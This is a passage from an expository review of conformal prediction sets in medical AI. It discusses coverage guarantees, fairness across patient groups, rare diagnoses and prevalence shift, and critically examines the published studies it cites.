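A developer can also improve the model's output before computing the scores. In *Test-time augmentation improves efficiency in conformal prediction*, Shanmugam, Lu and colleagues (2025) ran a network on several altered versions of each image, such as cropped, flipped or rotated ones, and combined the predictions. They used 20% of the labelled data to learn how much weight to give each version and kept the rest for calibration, which preserves exchangeability.

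The sets shrank by 10% to 14% on average with no loss of coverage. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the mean RAPS set fell from 5.6 labels to 4.9 at 95% coverage and from 37.8 to 31.2 at 99%. The method often moved the true label up the ranking even when it stayed far from the top, for example from 200th to 100th place. Such a move doesn't improve the accuracy of the top label, but it can shorten the set, which has to extend down the ranking far enough to include the true label.

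MIT EECS's *Making AI models more trustworthy for high-stakes settings* uses chest X-rays as its example and mentions reductions of up to 30%, but the tests used photographs of everyday objects, wild species and birds. Medical images may respond differently. A mirror flip that is harmless for a bird can make a left kidney look like a right one, and these are separate labels in the CT dataset above. Jebeli and colleagues averaged 20 altered copies of each retinal photograph and got mixed results. For glaucoma, the general model's AUROC (the chance that it scores a diseased eye above a healthy one) rose from 0.908 to 0.922. For macular degeneration, the retinal model's fell from 0.883 to 0.810. Learned weights offer some protection because harmful alterations can get a weight of zero, as blurring consistently did in the MIT experiments.

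Shorter sets are easier to read, though whether people make better decisions with them is a matter for the experiments with lay participants.

### The rescue rate

Advocates of prediction sets often point to cases in which the model's top label is wrong but the set contains the right one. In *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness*, Hu, Tripodi and colleagues (2026) define the rescue rate as the share of a model's errors in which this happens. They applied LAC at a 90% target to models that classified breast and lung cancers from tissue slides, gene activity or both. Across four tasks, the rescue rate was 79.7%, which they describe as a meaningful safety net.

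The figure contains less information than it seems to. If every set includes the top label, coverage equals accuracy plus the rescued share of the errors, so

rescue rate = (coverage − accuracy) / (1 − accuracy).

This formula reproduces the rates for all four tasks. At exactly 90% coverage it becomes 1 − 0.10/(1 − accuracy), which rises as accuracy falls. The rescue rate is 50% for a model with 80% accuracy and 83% for a model with 40% accuracy. The highest rescue rates in the study were likewise in the two lung tasks, where the models were right less than half the time.

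The rate also rises with set size, since a set that lists every label rescues every error. To allow for this, one can compare the rate with the share of errors that sets of the same size would rescue if they kept the top label and filled the other places at random. With K labels, that share is (mean set size − 1)/(K − 1), assuming that misclassified patients get sets of average size.

| Task | Labels | Accuracy | Mean set size | Rescue rate | Rescue rate with random filling |
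|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast: loss of heterozygosity (a form of genetic damage) | 3 | 59.6% | 1.99 | 75.7% | 49% |
| Breast: cancer subtype | 4 | 64.1% | 2.00 | 72.6% | 33% |
| Lung: biopsy site | 3 | 45.6% | 2.55 | 87.3% | 78% |
| Lung: tumour site | 3 | 44.4% | 2.51 | 84.8% | 75% |

The breast cancer sets rescue far more errors than random filling would, so the model's second and third choices are informative there. For the lung tasks the advantage is only about ten points, and some of that is probably because misclassified patients get longer sets than average. A stricter comparison for the breast tasks, where sets average about two labels, would be a list of the two most likely labels for every patient. Hu and colleagues do not report how often such a list would contain the true label, so the rescue rate cannot show that conformal sets do better than this simpler method.

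### When there are only two or three labels

Much of medical screening asks a yes-or-no question, so a prediction set can only be healthy, diseased, both or empty. A set with both labels amounts to abstaining, so the useful sets are those with one label. If no sets are empty, all the misses are one-label sets. Suppose coverage is 90% and half the patients get both labels. The misses, 10% of all patients, then fall within the half who get one label. One-label sets are therefore wrong 20% of the time, twice as often as a doctor would expect if she applied the 90% figure to them.

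For such tasks, the share of patients who get one label and the error rate among them are more informative than coverage or mean set size. Jebeli and colleagues report a related measure, the largest share of photographs a model can answer by itself with at most 5% errors. For glaucoma, the best combination of model and method answered 61%. For diabetic retinopathy, none answered more than 6%, although its conformal sets had close to 90% coverage throughout.

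With three labels, a set of two still excludes one, but the sets in the lung tasks were mostly large. If no sets were empty, the mean size and the share of one-label sets imply that 57% of patients in the biopsy-site task got all three labels, which excludes nothing, while 42% got two and 1.4% got one. The labels were upper lobe, lower lobe and "lung, not otherwise specified". The last can overlap with the other two, which may explain part of the difficulty.

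A patient from the breast cancer study had a more informative set. The model gave a probability of 0.368 to a subtype with low levels of the protein HER2 and 0.364 to the true subtype, which is HER2-negative. The top label alone would have wrongly suggested that she was eligible for a drug aimed at HER2-low tumours. The set contained three of the four labels, enough to prompt further HER2 testing. A doctor could have ordered the test after seeing the two nearly equal probabilities, so the set added only that it excluded the fourth label, triple-negative cancer.

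## Coverage in different patient groups

Suppose a hospital's prediction sets contain the correct diagnosis for 94% of patients in a group that makes up four fifths of its population, but for only 74% of the rest. Average coverage is 0.8 × 94% + 0.2 × 74% = 90%, which meets a 90% target. But the sets miss the correct diagnosis for 26% of patients in the smaller group, more than four times the 6% rate in the larger group.

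A single threshold for all patients gives lower coverage in groups where the true diagnosis tends to score worse. The model may have seen fewer such patients in training, or their disease may be harder to recognise. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme example, in which a method has 95% coverage overall but is wrong for every patient under 25, because coverage among older patients is high enough to compensate.

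### Why no method can promise coverage for each individual

Ideally, coverage would be 90% among patients who share every recorded feature with the patient being diagnosed. Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that no method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data, unless its sets are too large to be useful.

The reason is that a photograph of a lesion never recurs pixel for pixel, so the calibration cases contain no direct evidence about patients with exactly this image. The calibration data would look the same whether every such patient had melanoma or every one had an ordinary mole. A method that guarantees 90% coverage in both situations has to list each of these diagnoses, and likewise every other candidate, at least 90% of the time. With the four skin conditions of the earlier example, the sets must contain at least 3.6 labels on average, as with the random-noise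 score. For numeric outcomes, such as a fall in blood pressure, the prediction intervals would have to be infinitely long on average.

The proof does not apply to features that recur. If the hospital records only sex and age band, many patients share each combination, so coverage within each one is possible. If a statistician assumes that similar patients have similar risks, coverage for individuals also becomes approximately right as the sample grows, but this guarantee depends on the assumption. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* lists similar impossibility proofs for estimating the mean or median outcome of patients with given features, so the obstacle is not limited to prediction sets.

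Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker guarantee, 95% coverage in every subgroup, however defined, that makes up at least 10% of the population. A crude way to achieve this is to require 99.5% coverage overall. Even if all the misses, 0.5% of patients, fell into one such subgroup, they would make up at most 5% of it. The sets would be much larger than ordinary 95% sets, but Barber and colleagues prove that essentially no method can do better, because a finite sample can't rule out that the misses are concentrated in a subgroup nobody thought to check.

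A coverage guarantee can be useful if it applies only to a limited list of subgroups. The size of the list is measured by its VC dimension, the largest number of patients that the subgroups can divide up in every possible way. For subgroups of the form "patients similar to this one on d measurements", the VC dimension is d + 1. With five blood tests it is 6, which is low enough for a useful guarantee with a large sample. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers, so for subgroups based on raw pixel similarity the VC dimension is also about 150,000, and the crude solution is the best available until there are about 75,000 patients.

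### A separate threshold for each group

The simplest method divides patients into a limited number of groups that don't overlap. The hospital computes a separate threshold from each group's calibration cases and applies it to new patients in that group. The ranking proof then holds within each group, so coverage is at least 90% in every one. Vovk and colleagues introduced the idea in 2003 as Mandrian conformal prediction. Romano, Barber and colleagues (2019) proposed it as a fairness standard called equalized coverage in *With Malice Towards None*.

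One study used a US survey of 15,656 people to compare a single threshold with separate thresholds for white and non-white people. It predicted how much medical care each person used from 139 features such as age, insurance and health status. The outcome is a number, so each prediction is an interval. With a single threshold and a 90% target, the intervals covered 92.0% of non-white people and 87.1% of white people, and were equally long for both groups. With separate thresholds, coverage was 90.4% for non-white people and 90.2% for white people. The intervals became 6% shorter for non-white people and 8% longer for white people.

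Romano and colleagues also removed most of the gap with a single threshold by using a score that adjusts for how much the outcome varies among similar people. The resulting intervals contained the true outcome for 90.5% of non-white and 89.4% of white people. This result comes from one dataset, whereas separate thresholds come with a coverage guarantee for each group. They also found it better to train one model on everyone and separate the groups only at calibration, because a separate model for each group learns from less data and gave longer intervals.

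Calibrating each group separately leaves few calibration cases for small groups. A hospital with 500 calibration cases has only 20 from a group that makes up 4% of its patients. By the Beta distribution described earlier, the group's true coverage has a standard deviation of 6 percentage points and an 18% chance of being below 85%.

The hospital also has to know each patient's group, both when it calibrates the prediction sets and when it uses them. Romano and colleagues note that the law sometimes forbids decision makers from knowing or using a protected attribute such as race. They reply that leaving the attribute out doesn't prevent discrimination, and that nobody can measure a gap between groups without recording who belongs to each.

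### Groups that overlap

A 70-year-old woman with dark skin belongs to an age group, a sex and a skin type. Four age bands, two sexes and six skin types make 48 combinations, so 1,000 calibration cases would leave an average of 21 for each. An alternative to calibrating each combination separately, from Barber and colleagues, is to compute a threshold for each of her three groups and use the highest. This maintains the coverage guarantee for all three groups but can give very long prediction sets.

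Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, instead build the threshold as a sum of adjustments, one for each group the patient belongs to. They fit the adjustments to the calibration cases and the new patient together, so that coverage comes out right in all the groups at once. For any list of groups, coverage in each is at least 1 − α and at most

1 − α + (number of groups) / ((n + 1) × the group's share of patients).

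In the example, which has 12 groups and 1,000 calibration cases, coverage among women, who are half the patients, can exceed 90% by at most 2.4 percentage points. For a skin type that makes up 4% of patients, the limit is 30 points, which has no effect because coverage cannot exceed 100%, so these patients' sets could be larger than necessary. With 10,000 calibration cases, this limit falls to 3 points. A randomised version of the method gives exactly 90% coverage in every group, but each patient's set then depends partly on chance.

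The method is also slower, because it must be fitted again for each new patient. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that the optimisation sometimes takes a lot of computation and turns to versions that fit the thresholds once, in advance. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the approach to groups that depend on the diagnosis as well as the patient's features, and to partial membership of a group.

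All these methods guarantee coverage only for groups specified in advance. If the list contains "over 65" and "skin type 6" but not their combination, coverage can be 90% in each group and much lower among patients over 65 with skin type 6. A hospital that suspects this problem has to add the combination to the list, which requires more calibration cases.

### Skin type, age and sex in practice

In *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging*, Lu, Lemay and colleagues (2021) interviewed four clinicians from a large hospital system about how they might use prediction sets, then tested group thresholds on skin lesions. The clinicians were a neuroradiologist, a radiologist, a neurologist and a clinical fellow, with 5 to 20 years of experience. The radiologist wanted categories such as "uncertain" instead of percentages, saying, "Don't overwhelm the radiologist with 83% or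 87%." Two of the four suggested that in some settings a system should not show low-confidence predictions. The fellow asked for dashboards that would reveal bias by age or race.

Lu and colleagues identified two uses from the interviews. One is ruling out a dangerous condition. For example, a patient with a suspected stroke gets a CT scan to exclude bleeding, because clot-dissolving drugs would worsen it. The other is ruling in a critical condition, such as in a crowded emergency department, where staff need to find patients who require immediate care and discharge healthy ones.

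The test used 16,577 photographs of 114 skin conditions, 11 of them malignant, with each patient's skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, where 1 is the lightest and 6 the darkest. Type 6 made up only about 4% of the photographs. Lu and colleagues applied APS and RAPS with a single threshold and again with one threshold per skin type. They measured the differences in coverage and set size between skin types, taken over all pairs:

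| Method, at a 90% target | Coverage gap | Set-size gap |
|---|---|---|
| APS, one threshold | 2.6 points | 3.5 labels |
| APS, threshold per skin type | 2.4 points | 9.7 labels |
| RAPS, one threshold | 2.6 points | 3.6 labels |
| RAPS, threshold per skin type | 2.2 points | 9.1 labels |

The coverage gap barely changed, while the set-size gap grew to more than 2.5 times its former size. The paper's formula divides by the number of groups instead of the number of pairs, so the true average gaps are probably smaller, but this affects all the rows equally. Coverage was already similar across skin types, so there was little to improve. The remaining gap may be due to chance. Type 6 has about 660 photographs, and if a fifth of them were used for calibration, coverage in that group would vary by about 2.6 percentage points from one calibration sample to another.

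The prediction sets were longest for skin types 1 and 6. Lu and colleagues suggest this is because lighter skin has more malignant lesions (15% of photographs for type 1, 10% for type 6) and type 6 is rare in the data. They think the longer sets accurately reflect the model's uncertainty.

The sets were poor at ruling out cancer. Lu and colleagues counted a success when the set for a patient without cancer contained none of the 11 malignant conditions, and in their charts this happened for at most about 20% of such patients, whatever the skin type or method. Ruling in succeeded for more than 85% of patients with cancer, but this only required the right malignant condition to appear somewhere in the set. Because the sets usually included a malignant condition even for patients without cancer, they couldn't serve as the rule-out tool the clinicians wanted, and group thresholds didn't change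 that. Equal coverage by skin type also doesn't ensure equal coverage of melanoma within each type, which would require separate thresholds for each diagnosis as well.

*Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model* looked at age, sex and ethnicity. The researchers put a small classifier on top of Google's Derm Foundation, a large network pre-trained on skin images, and built sets with 80% coverage for two public collections. The first had 4,654 test images and eight diagnoses and came mostly from white patients. Most of its sets had one or two labels. The second had 1,274 test images and twelve diagnoses and came from patients at a hospital in Asia. Most of its sets had several labels.

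This does not show that the model serves Asian patients worse, because the Asian collection also has different images and more possible diagnoses. It has no data on age or sex, so the researchers could compare those groups only in the other collection. There, the true label was among the two most likely in the set between 80% and 100% of the time for men and women in three age bands. The researchers did not report coverage by group, which is what equalized coverage is about. Their figures are also hard to reconcile with the overall coverage they found, which was almost exactly the 80% target. Coverage can't be lower than the measure they reported, so it would be at least 80% in every group and above 80% in most. The study therefore offers a way to display uncertainty by group, but only weak evidence that the model is fair.

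### Do equal coverage and equal benefit go together?

Lu and colleagues' result illustrates a general trade-off between coverage and set size. For a given model and score, the only way to raise coverage in a group is to add labels to its prediction sets. If the model is worse for one group, equal coverage requires larger sets for that group and smaller ones for the others, and larger sets may be less useful to clinicians.

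Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, tested whether differences in coverage between groups affect people's decisions. They recruited 600 paid volunteers online, 200 for each of three tasks: naming a person's occupation from a photograph shown for one second, naming it from a short biography, and naming the emotion in a voice recording. Groups were defined by the age of the person in the photograph, or by the sex of the biography's subject or the speaker. In each task, 50 people worked without help and 50 with each of three kinds of set: one threshold for everyone, one threshold per group, or an "average-k" list, which includes every label above a single probability cutoff chosen to give a certain average length. All three kinds had about 90% coverage. Each person answered 50 questions after 20 practice ones.

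Cresswell and colleagues estimated how much each kind of set raised the odds of a correct answer in each group, compared with no help. For each kind of set, the benefit ratio in the last column is the highest group estimate divided by the lowest, so a ratio of 1 means that every group gained equally.

| Task | Sets | Coverage gap | Set-size gap | Benefit ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (four age groups) | Average-k | 5.8 points | 1.10 labels | 1.11 |
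| | One threshold | 11.4 points | 0.75 labels | 1.26 |
| | Threshold per group | 2.6 points | 3.16 labels | 1.51 |
| Biographies (women, men) | Average-k | 3.3 points | 0.01 labels | 1.34 |
| | One threshold | 2.7 points | 0.03 labels | 1.12 |
| | Threshold per group | 0.0 points | 0.43 labels | 1.33 |
| Voices (women, men) | Average-k | 2.8 points | 0.12 labels | 1.02 |
| | One threshold | 3.9 points | 0.07 labels | 1.01 |
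| | Threshold per group | 0.6 points | 0.71 labels | 1.28 |

In all three tasks, setting a separate threshold for each group made coverage more equal than a single threshold did, but made the benefit less equal. In the photograph task, separate thresholds raised the odds of a correct answer by 37% for photographs of young people, whom the model recognised best, and lowered them by 9% for photographs of people over 65. A single threshold raised the odds for the older group by 8%. Across the experiments, differences in benefit between groups followed differences in set size and in the share of single-label sets much more closely than differences in coverage. Cresswell and colleagues therefore recommend aiming for equal set size, or an equal share of single-label sets, instead of equal coverage.

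The experiment was pre-registered and all three results went in the same direction, but three out of three would go that way by chance one time in eight. The benefit ratio can never be below 1, so chance alone pushes it up, especially with four groups. Cresswell and colleagues present it as a descriptive statistic. The 9% fall for older people was not statistically significant. The result for the average-k lists in the biographies task is hard to explain by set size, because the lists were equally long for women and men, yet the benefit ratio was as high as with thresholds per group.

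The recommendation itself is untested, because none of the four conditions was designed to make set sizes equal, though some happened to be. The participants were also lay people who had to pick one answer immediately, whereas a doctor who sees a long list can order another test. That might make long sets less harmful in a clinic, or it might lead to more biopsies for the worse-served group, and the experiment can't show which.

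### The case for equal coverage

Romano and colleagues anticipated this complaint in 2019. They accept that intervals of unequal length can look unfair, and they regard equal coverage with equal length as the mark of truly fair treatment. But they want decision makers to see any difference in length, because it shows that the model's predictions are less certain for one group. More data from that group, more informative measurements or a better algorithm may reduce the difference, but people have less reason to seek these improvements if they cannot see the problem. Lu and colleagues add that disease prevalence differs between groups for genetic, social and behavioural reasons, so a statistical parity rule applied without clinical context could mislead.

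The argument for equal coverage is strongest when someone relies on the stated rate. In the opening example, forcing the two groups' sets to the same length could leave the smaller group at 74% coverage while the screen shows 90%. A doctor who uses the set to exclude a diagnosis would then be wrong about those patients far more often than she has been told. Cresswell and colleagues would answer that coverage is a property of the procedure and that patients care about outcomes. Both points are correct, but equal coverage matters more when doctors stop looking for a disease because it is missing from the set, while set size matters more when they treat the set as a hint and make up their own minds.

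*Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression* (2023) proposes another definition of equal coverage, which requires the same coverage for people in different groups who have the same true outcome. Sick women and sick men, for example, would have equal coverage. The paper finds that this is generally incompatible with equalized coverage, so a hospital would generally have to choose between them. Cresswell and colleagues also object to this definition because it concerns coverage and not outcomes.

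Part of the conflict comes from requiring exactly 90% coverage in every group. In the opening example, separate thresholds would lower the larger group's coverage from 94% to 90%, shortening its sets while lengthening the smaller group's. A hospital could instead give each patient the higher of the overall threshold and their group's threshold. The larger group would stay at 94%, the smaller would rise to 90%, and overall coverage would be 93.2%. The smaller group's sets would still be longer, and only a model that recognises that group's diseases better could shorten them without missing more diagnoses.

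## Coverage for rare and dangerous diagnoses

Suppose 2% of a hospital's patients have a certain disease, and their prediction sets never include it. If the sets contain the correct diagnosis for 92% of the other patients, overall coverage is 0.98 × 92% = 90.2%, which meets a 90% target. A system can meet that target while missing every patient with diseases that together affect up to 10% of patients, provided it covers everyone else.

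*Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical system for head CT scans whose sets list only common, fairly harmless conditions, such as "normal" and "concussion", and never a bleed inside the skull. Real classifiers show milder versions of this problem. On ImageNet, with a 90% target, the sets included the correct label for 89.8% of all photographs, but for only 50.8% of the water jugs and 99.2% of the flamingos. Rare diseases are likely to have low coverage too, because the model has seen few examples of them and the common diagnoses, which supply most of the calibration cases, largely determine the threshold.

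### A threshold for each diagnosis

Class-conditional conformal prediction computes a separate threshold for each diagnosis, using the calibration cases with that diagnosis. It is the Mondrian method from the previous section, with diagnosis as the group. Because the procedure tests every candidate diagnosis, it can compare each score with the threshold for that diagnosis.

In the skin example, every diagnosis needed a probability of at least 0.28 to enter the set. Suppose the melanoma cases alone give a threshold of 0.90, so that melanoma needs a probability of only 0.10. For a patient with probabilities of 0.85 for naevus and 0.12 for melanoma, the set would have included only naevus before, and now includes both.

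The ranking proof then applies to melanoma patients, so the set includes melanoma for at least 90% of them. If this holds for every diagnosis, overall coverage is also at least 90%.

If "melanoma is in the set" counts as a positive test, coverage among melanoma patients is what clinicians call sensitivity, the share of people with a disease whom a test flags. The hospital chooses this number in advance and can require 99% for a bleed and 90% for a concussion, although a target for each disease is only a rough way to weigh errors by harm. The coverage guarantee does not limit false alarms. It still holds if prevalence changes, as long as the disease itself looks the same.

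### How many cases a rare disease needs

The threshold for a disease is the k-th smallest of its n calibration scores, with k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉. This score exists only if k is at most n, which requires (n+1)(1−α) ≤ n, or n ≥ 1/α − 1. The minimums of 9, 19 and 99 cases given earlier for the whole calibration sample therefore apply to each diagnosis separately.

| Coverage target | Cases of the disease | Calibration patients, if 2% have it | Calibration patients, if 1 in 1,000 has it |
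|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 450 | 9,000 |
| 95% | 19 | 950 | 19,000 |
| 99% | 99 | 4,950 | 99,000 |

The last two columns give the sample sizes that contain enough cases on average, but nearly half of all samples of 450 patients would contain fewer than nine with the disease.

When a disease has too few calibration cases, its threshold is infinite and it enters every patient's set. In *Robust Conformal Prediction for Infrequent Classes*, Papaioannou, Jäger and colleagues (2026) predicted patients' main discharge diagnosis from their admission notes. In their largest task, with 1,054 possible diagnoses, a calibration sample of 1,000 patients contained 313 of the diagnoses on average, only about 17 of which had ten or more cases. Guaranteeing 90% coverage for each diagnosis would therefore put more than 1,000 diagnoses in every set.

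A disease that just reaches the minimum number of calibration cases has a finite threshold, but that threshold is as unstable as any other based on a small sample. With ten cases and a 90% target, there is a 10.7% chance that coverage for the disease is below 80%.

### Parkinson's disease and similar conditions

Bi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records*, used separate thresholds for a diagnosis with few cases. They studied the records of 3,434 people in a Canadian research network. Of these, 2,853 had Parkinson's disease, 410 were healthy and 171 were in an "atypical" category, which includes conditions that resemble Parkinson's, such as multiple system atrophy. The typical record lacked about three quarters of the entries the models could use.

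The coverage targets were 90% for Parkinson's disease and for healthy people, and 95% for the atypical category. Each calibration sample contained a fifth of the participants, including about 34 atypical cases, more than the 19 that a 95% target requires. With 34 cases, k is also 34, so the atypical case whose record fitted the atypical label worst set that label's threshold for everyone. Expected coverage is then 34/35, or 97%, close to the 98% that Bi and colleagues observed with the basic conformal set.

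They compared six ways of reporting the diagnosis, labelled A0 to A5:

| Rule | What the doctor would see | Atypical cases whose list included the atypical label | Mean number of labels | Lists with all three labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | The most likely label only | 10.3% | 1.00 | 0% |
| A1 | A conformal set from the same probabilities | 98.1% | 1.85 | 13.8% |
| A2 | Every label found in any of 21 sets, which differ in the model or in assumptions about missing entries | 100% | 2.29 | 31.7% |
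| A3 | One set, from the 21 scores combined and recalibrated | 96.7% | 1.81 | 9.1% |
| A4 | The A3 set, enlarged if it has one label and seems unreliable | not in the main comparison | | |
| A5 | The A4 set, enlarged further where a formula for the cost of errors favours it | 97.3% | 2.04 | 22.0% |

A0 was right for 89.3% of the test records, but answering "Parkinson's" every time would have been right for 83.1%. A0 recognised only 53 of the 513 atypical test records (the researchers tested each participant three times). A1 used the same probabilities and included the atypical label for 503 of those records.

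The atypical category includes multiple system atrophy, essential tremor, a sleep disorder and other conditions, so 97% coverage for the category does not ensure 97% coverage for multiple system atrophy. Similarly, overall coverage does not ensure the same coverage for the category.

### Does it help to name the rare disease every time?

A2 never missed an atypical case, but it put the atypical label on 97.5% of all lists. By Bi and colleagues' counts, 5.1% of the records with that label on their list were atypical, compared with 5.0% of all records, so the label was almost useless for identifying atypical cases. Using it this often also risks alert fatigue, in which clinicians stop paying attention to a warning they see for nearly every patient.

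The atypical label works like a sensitive test, which is useful mainly when it is negative. A5 left the label off 2,336 lists, and only 14 of those records (0.6%) were atypical. A doctor who sees a list without the label can lower her estimate of the chance of an atypical condition from 5.0% to 0.6%. When the label is present, the chance rises only to 6.3%, so she should read it as "not excluded" rather than as a warning.

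This use depends on the label being absent reasonably often, and it was absent from 23% of the A5 lists. A disease with too few calibration cases appears on every list, so the list can never rule it out. A fixed notice that the system cannot exclude the disease would then give the doctor the same information and keep the list shorter.

Lists with only the rare label also need care. Under A3, 180 of the 298 lists with only the atypical label were wrong. High coverage for a disease limits how often the system misses it, but most people given the label may still not have it.

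These results come from 171 atypical participants in a single research network, and testing them three times does not increase the sample size. Bi and colleagues did not test whether clinicians make better decisions with the lists.

### Borrowing cases from other diagnoses

If a disease has too few cases for its own threshold, a developer can pool it with other diagnoses. Ding and colleagues pool classes whose scores are distributed alike, whatever the classes mean:

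1. Set aside part of the calibration data, and use it to compute several percentiles of the scores in each class, such as the 50th and the 90th.
2. Group the classes with similar percentiles, using a standard clustering algorithm.
3. Compute one threshold per group from the rest of the calibration data.
4. Give every class with too few cases to be grouped the ordinary threshold, computed from all classes.

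The guarantee is now 90% coverage for each group of classes. For a single class, coverage is at least 1−α−ε, where ε is the largest gap between the score distributions of any two classes in the same group. The user does not know ε.

Ding and colleagues tested the method on photographs with a 90% target. The table shows how far the coverage of each class was from 90% on average, followed by the mean set size:

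| Dataset | Average cases per class | One threshold | Threshold per class | Clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 10 | 5.2 points, 1.9 labels | 7.7 points, 354 labels | 4.9 points, 2.5 labels |
| ImageNet | 75 | 5.2 points, 1.9 labels | 2.8 points, 4.2 labels | 2.8 points, 2.7 labels |
| iNaturalist (663 families of living things, some much rarer than others) | 75 | 7.0 points, 3.2 labels | 4.8 points, 55 labels | 5.3 points, 3.8 labels |

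With ten cases per class, giving each class its own threshold made coverage less even than using a single threshold, and the resulting sets were useless. Clustering did well with 20 to 75 cases per class. Ding and colleagues recommend a single threshold when most classes have fewer than ten cases, and separate thresholds when every class has at least 100.

Clustering therefore does little for the rarest diseases, which get the ordinary threshold that caused the problem. In the hospital-notes study, almost all diagnoses were too rare to cluster, and the results were nearly identical to those with one threshold. According to *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification*, such methods also struggle when a few common classes dominate the calibration data.

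Papaioannou and colleagues instead group diagnoses by medical knowledge, for example by body system. A diagnosis with at least ten calibration cases keeps its own threshold, and a rarer one uses a threshold computed from all the cases in its group. In their example, rheumatic chorea, with 3 cases, shares a group with two other rheumatic diseases that have 17 and 12 cases. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) compares the two approaches and concludes that grouping by scores is better for conformal prediction, while grouping by a hierarchy gives more insight into the process.

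When diagnoses are grouped by hierarchy, the shared threshold guarantees 90% coverage for the group if every diagnosis in it uses that threshold. Here only the rare diagnoses use it, so the guarantee does not apply, and most of the scores used to set the threshold come from the common ones. A disease that makes up less than a tenth of its group could still be missing from the prediction set for every patient who has it, as in the example that opened this section.

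Papaioannou and colleagues tested prediction sets with a 90% coverage target on three hospital record datasets. For diagnoses with one to nine calibration cases, a single threshold gave average coverage of 72–79%, depending on the dataset. Grouping diagnoses by body system raised this to 78–83%, still below the target, and increased the mean set size from 12–28 diagnoses to 31–68. Some of the gain may come from the longer lists. In the task with 1,054 diagnoses, a rule with no coverage guarantee listed diagnoses until their recalibrated probabilities added up to 90%. Its average coverage was within 3 points of the grouped method's, with sets half as long.

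Their comparison with separate thresholds for each diagnosis is misleading. That method guarantees 90% coverage for every diagnosis, but its average coverage was only 24% in the largest task. The researchers left out any diagnosis that was absent from the calibration data instead of including it in every patient's prediction set. Diagnoses with one to nine cases had only 63% coverage, so the code probably also replaced infinite thresholds with finite ones.

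Other methods aim for better coverage of rare classes but guarantee only average coverage. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, divide each probability by the prevalence of the class. If a model gives 0.60 to a condition that 40% of patients have, the ratio is 1.5. If it gives 0.05 to one that 0.5% have, the ratio is 10, so the rarer condition enters the set first. They also propose setting each class's threshold between the ordinary one and one calibrated on that class alone. This guarantees overall coverage of only 1−2α, or 80% for a 90% target, though coverage stayed close to 90% in their tests. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Predicted Class Correction*, use the classifier's internal weights to estimate thresholds for classes with no calibration cases.

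### Limiting the errors among single answers

A hospital may care less about coverage than about errors in sets with a single label, which appear certain. As in the earlier example with two labels, these sets can be wrong much more often than the coverage target suggests.

*SCRIB* (Lin, Glass and colleagues, 2022) limits this error rate directly. For each diagnosis, the user sets a maximum error rate, such as 10%, among patients who have the disease and get a single label. A search then looks for thresholds that meet these limits while giving as few patients as possible more than one label. Sets with more than one label go to a human expert. SCRIB gives up the coverage guarantee, because a set of two labels can omit the correct diagnosis without counting as an error. To prove that the limits hold, the user needs another labelled sample not used in the search, although Lin and colleagues consider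 the difference this makes negligible in practice.

SCRIB was compared with separate conformal thresholds by measuring how far each method's error rates exceeded the limits, averaged over the classes. The limit was 10% for sleep stages and X-rays and 15% for heart rhythms.

| Task | Separate conformal thresholds | SCRIB |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep stages, first dataset | 4.2 points | 1.8 points |
| Sleep stages, second dataset | 7.2 points | 0.9 points |
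| Heart rhythms | 21.6 points | 0.9 points |
| Chest X-rays, including COVID-19 | 6.4 points | 3.7 points |

The comparison favours SCRIB because the conformal thresholds are designed to control coverage, not errors among single-label predictions. On the X-rays, SCRIB's advantage over the best alternative was not statistically significant. Only 34 of those images showed COVID-19, and half of these were used to choose the thresholds, so SCRIB also has little data for the rarest disease.

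Lin and colleagues also asked a neurologist specialising in sleep medicine to rate the sets for 50 sleep recordings on a scale of 1 to 5, with lower marks for sets that omitted a likely stage or listed too many. SCRIB's sets averaged 3.86, compared with 3.42 for sets that used one threshold for all stages. The difference was statistically significant, but it reflects one doctor's opinion and does not show whether the sets would improve her diagnoses.

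## When the disease is more or less common than in the calibration data

A referral hospital may calibrate its prediction sets on patients whom other doctors have already judged likely to be ill. The disease is far less common than in those calibration data when a general practice or screening programme adopts the same system, and far more common when an epidemic begins. Statisticians call this label shift when only the prevalence of each diagnosis changes and patients with a given diagnosis look the same as before. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) lists the season and how developers select cases as common causes of such changes.

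Suppose the prediction sets contain the correct label for 95% of healthy patients and 45% of diseased ones. In the hospital that supplied the calibration data, 10% of patients have the disease, so overall coverage is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%. In a clinic where 40% have it, the same model and threshold give 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 45% = 75%. Where only 1% have it, coverage rises to 94.5%, so an audit of overall coverage would not reveal a problem, although the sets still omit the correct label for 55% of diseased patients.

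A change in prevalence matters only because coverage differs between healthy and diseased patients. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, note that a model that separates the diagnoses almost perfectly would lose little coverage when prevalence changes. High accuracy alone does not guarantee this. In an experiment in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, a model trained to tell tumour from normal tissue classified 97.6% of image tiles correctly. Its prediction sets met their coverage targets on the original test tiles but missed them once the researchers resampled the tiles to change the proportions of tumour and normal tissue.

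### Weighting the calibration cases

Podkopaev and Ramdas repair the threshold by making the calibration sample resemble the new population. They give each calibration case a weight, which is the new prevalence of its diagnosis divided by the old one. The threshold then comes from a weighted version of the usual ranking:

1. For each candidate diagnosis, add up the weights of all the calibration cases, plus the weight that the new patient would have with that diagnosis.
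2. Go through the calibration scores from the lowest up, adding their weights, until the sum reaches 90% of that total.
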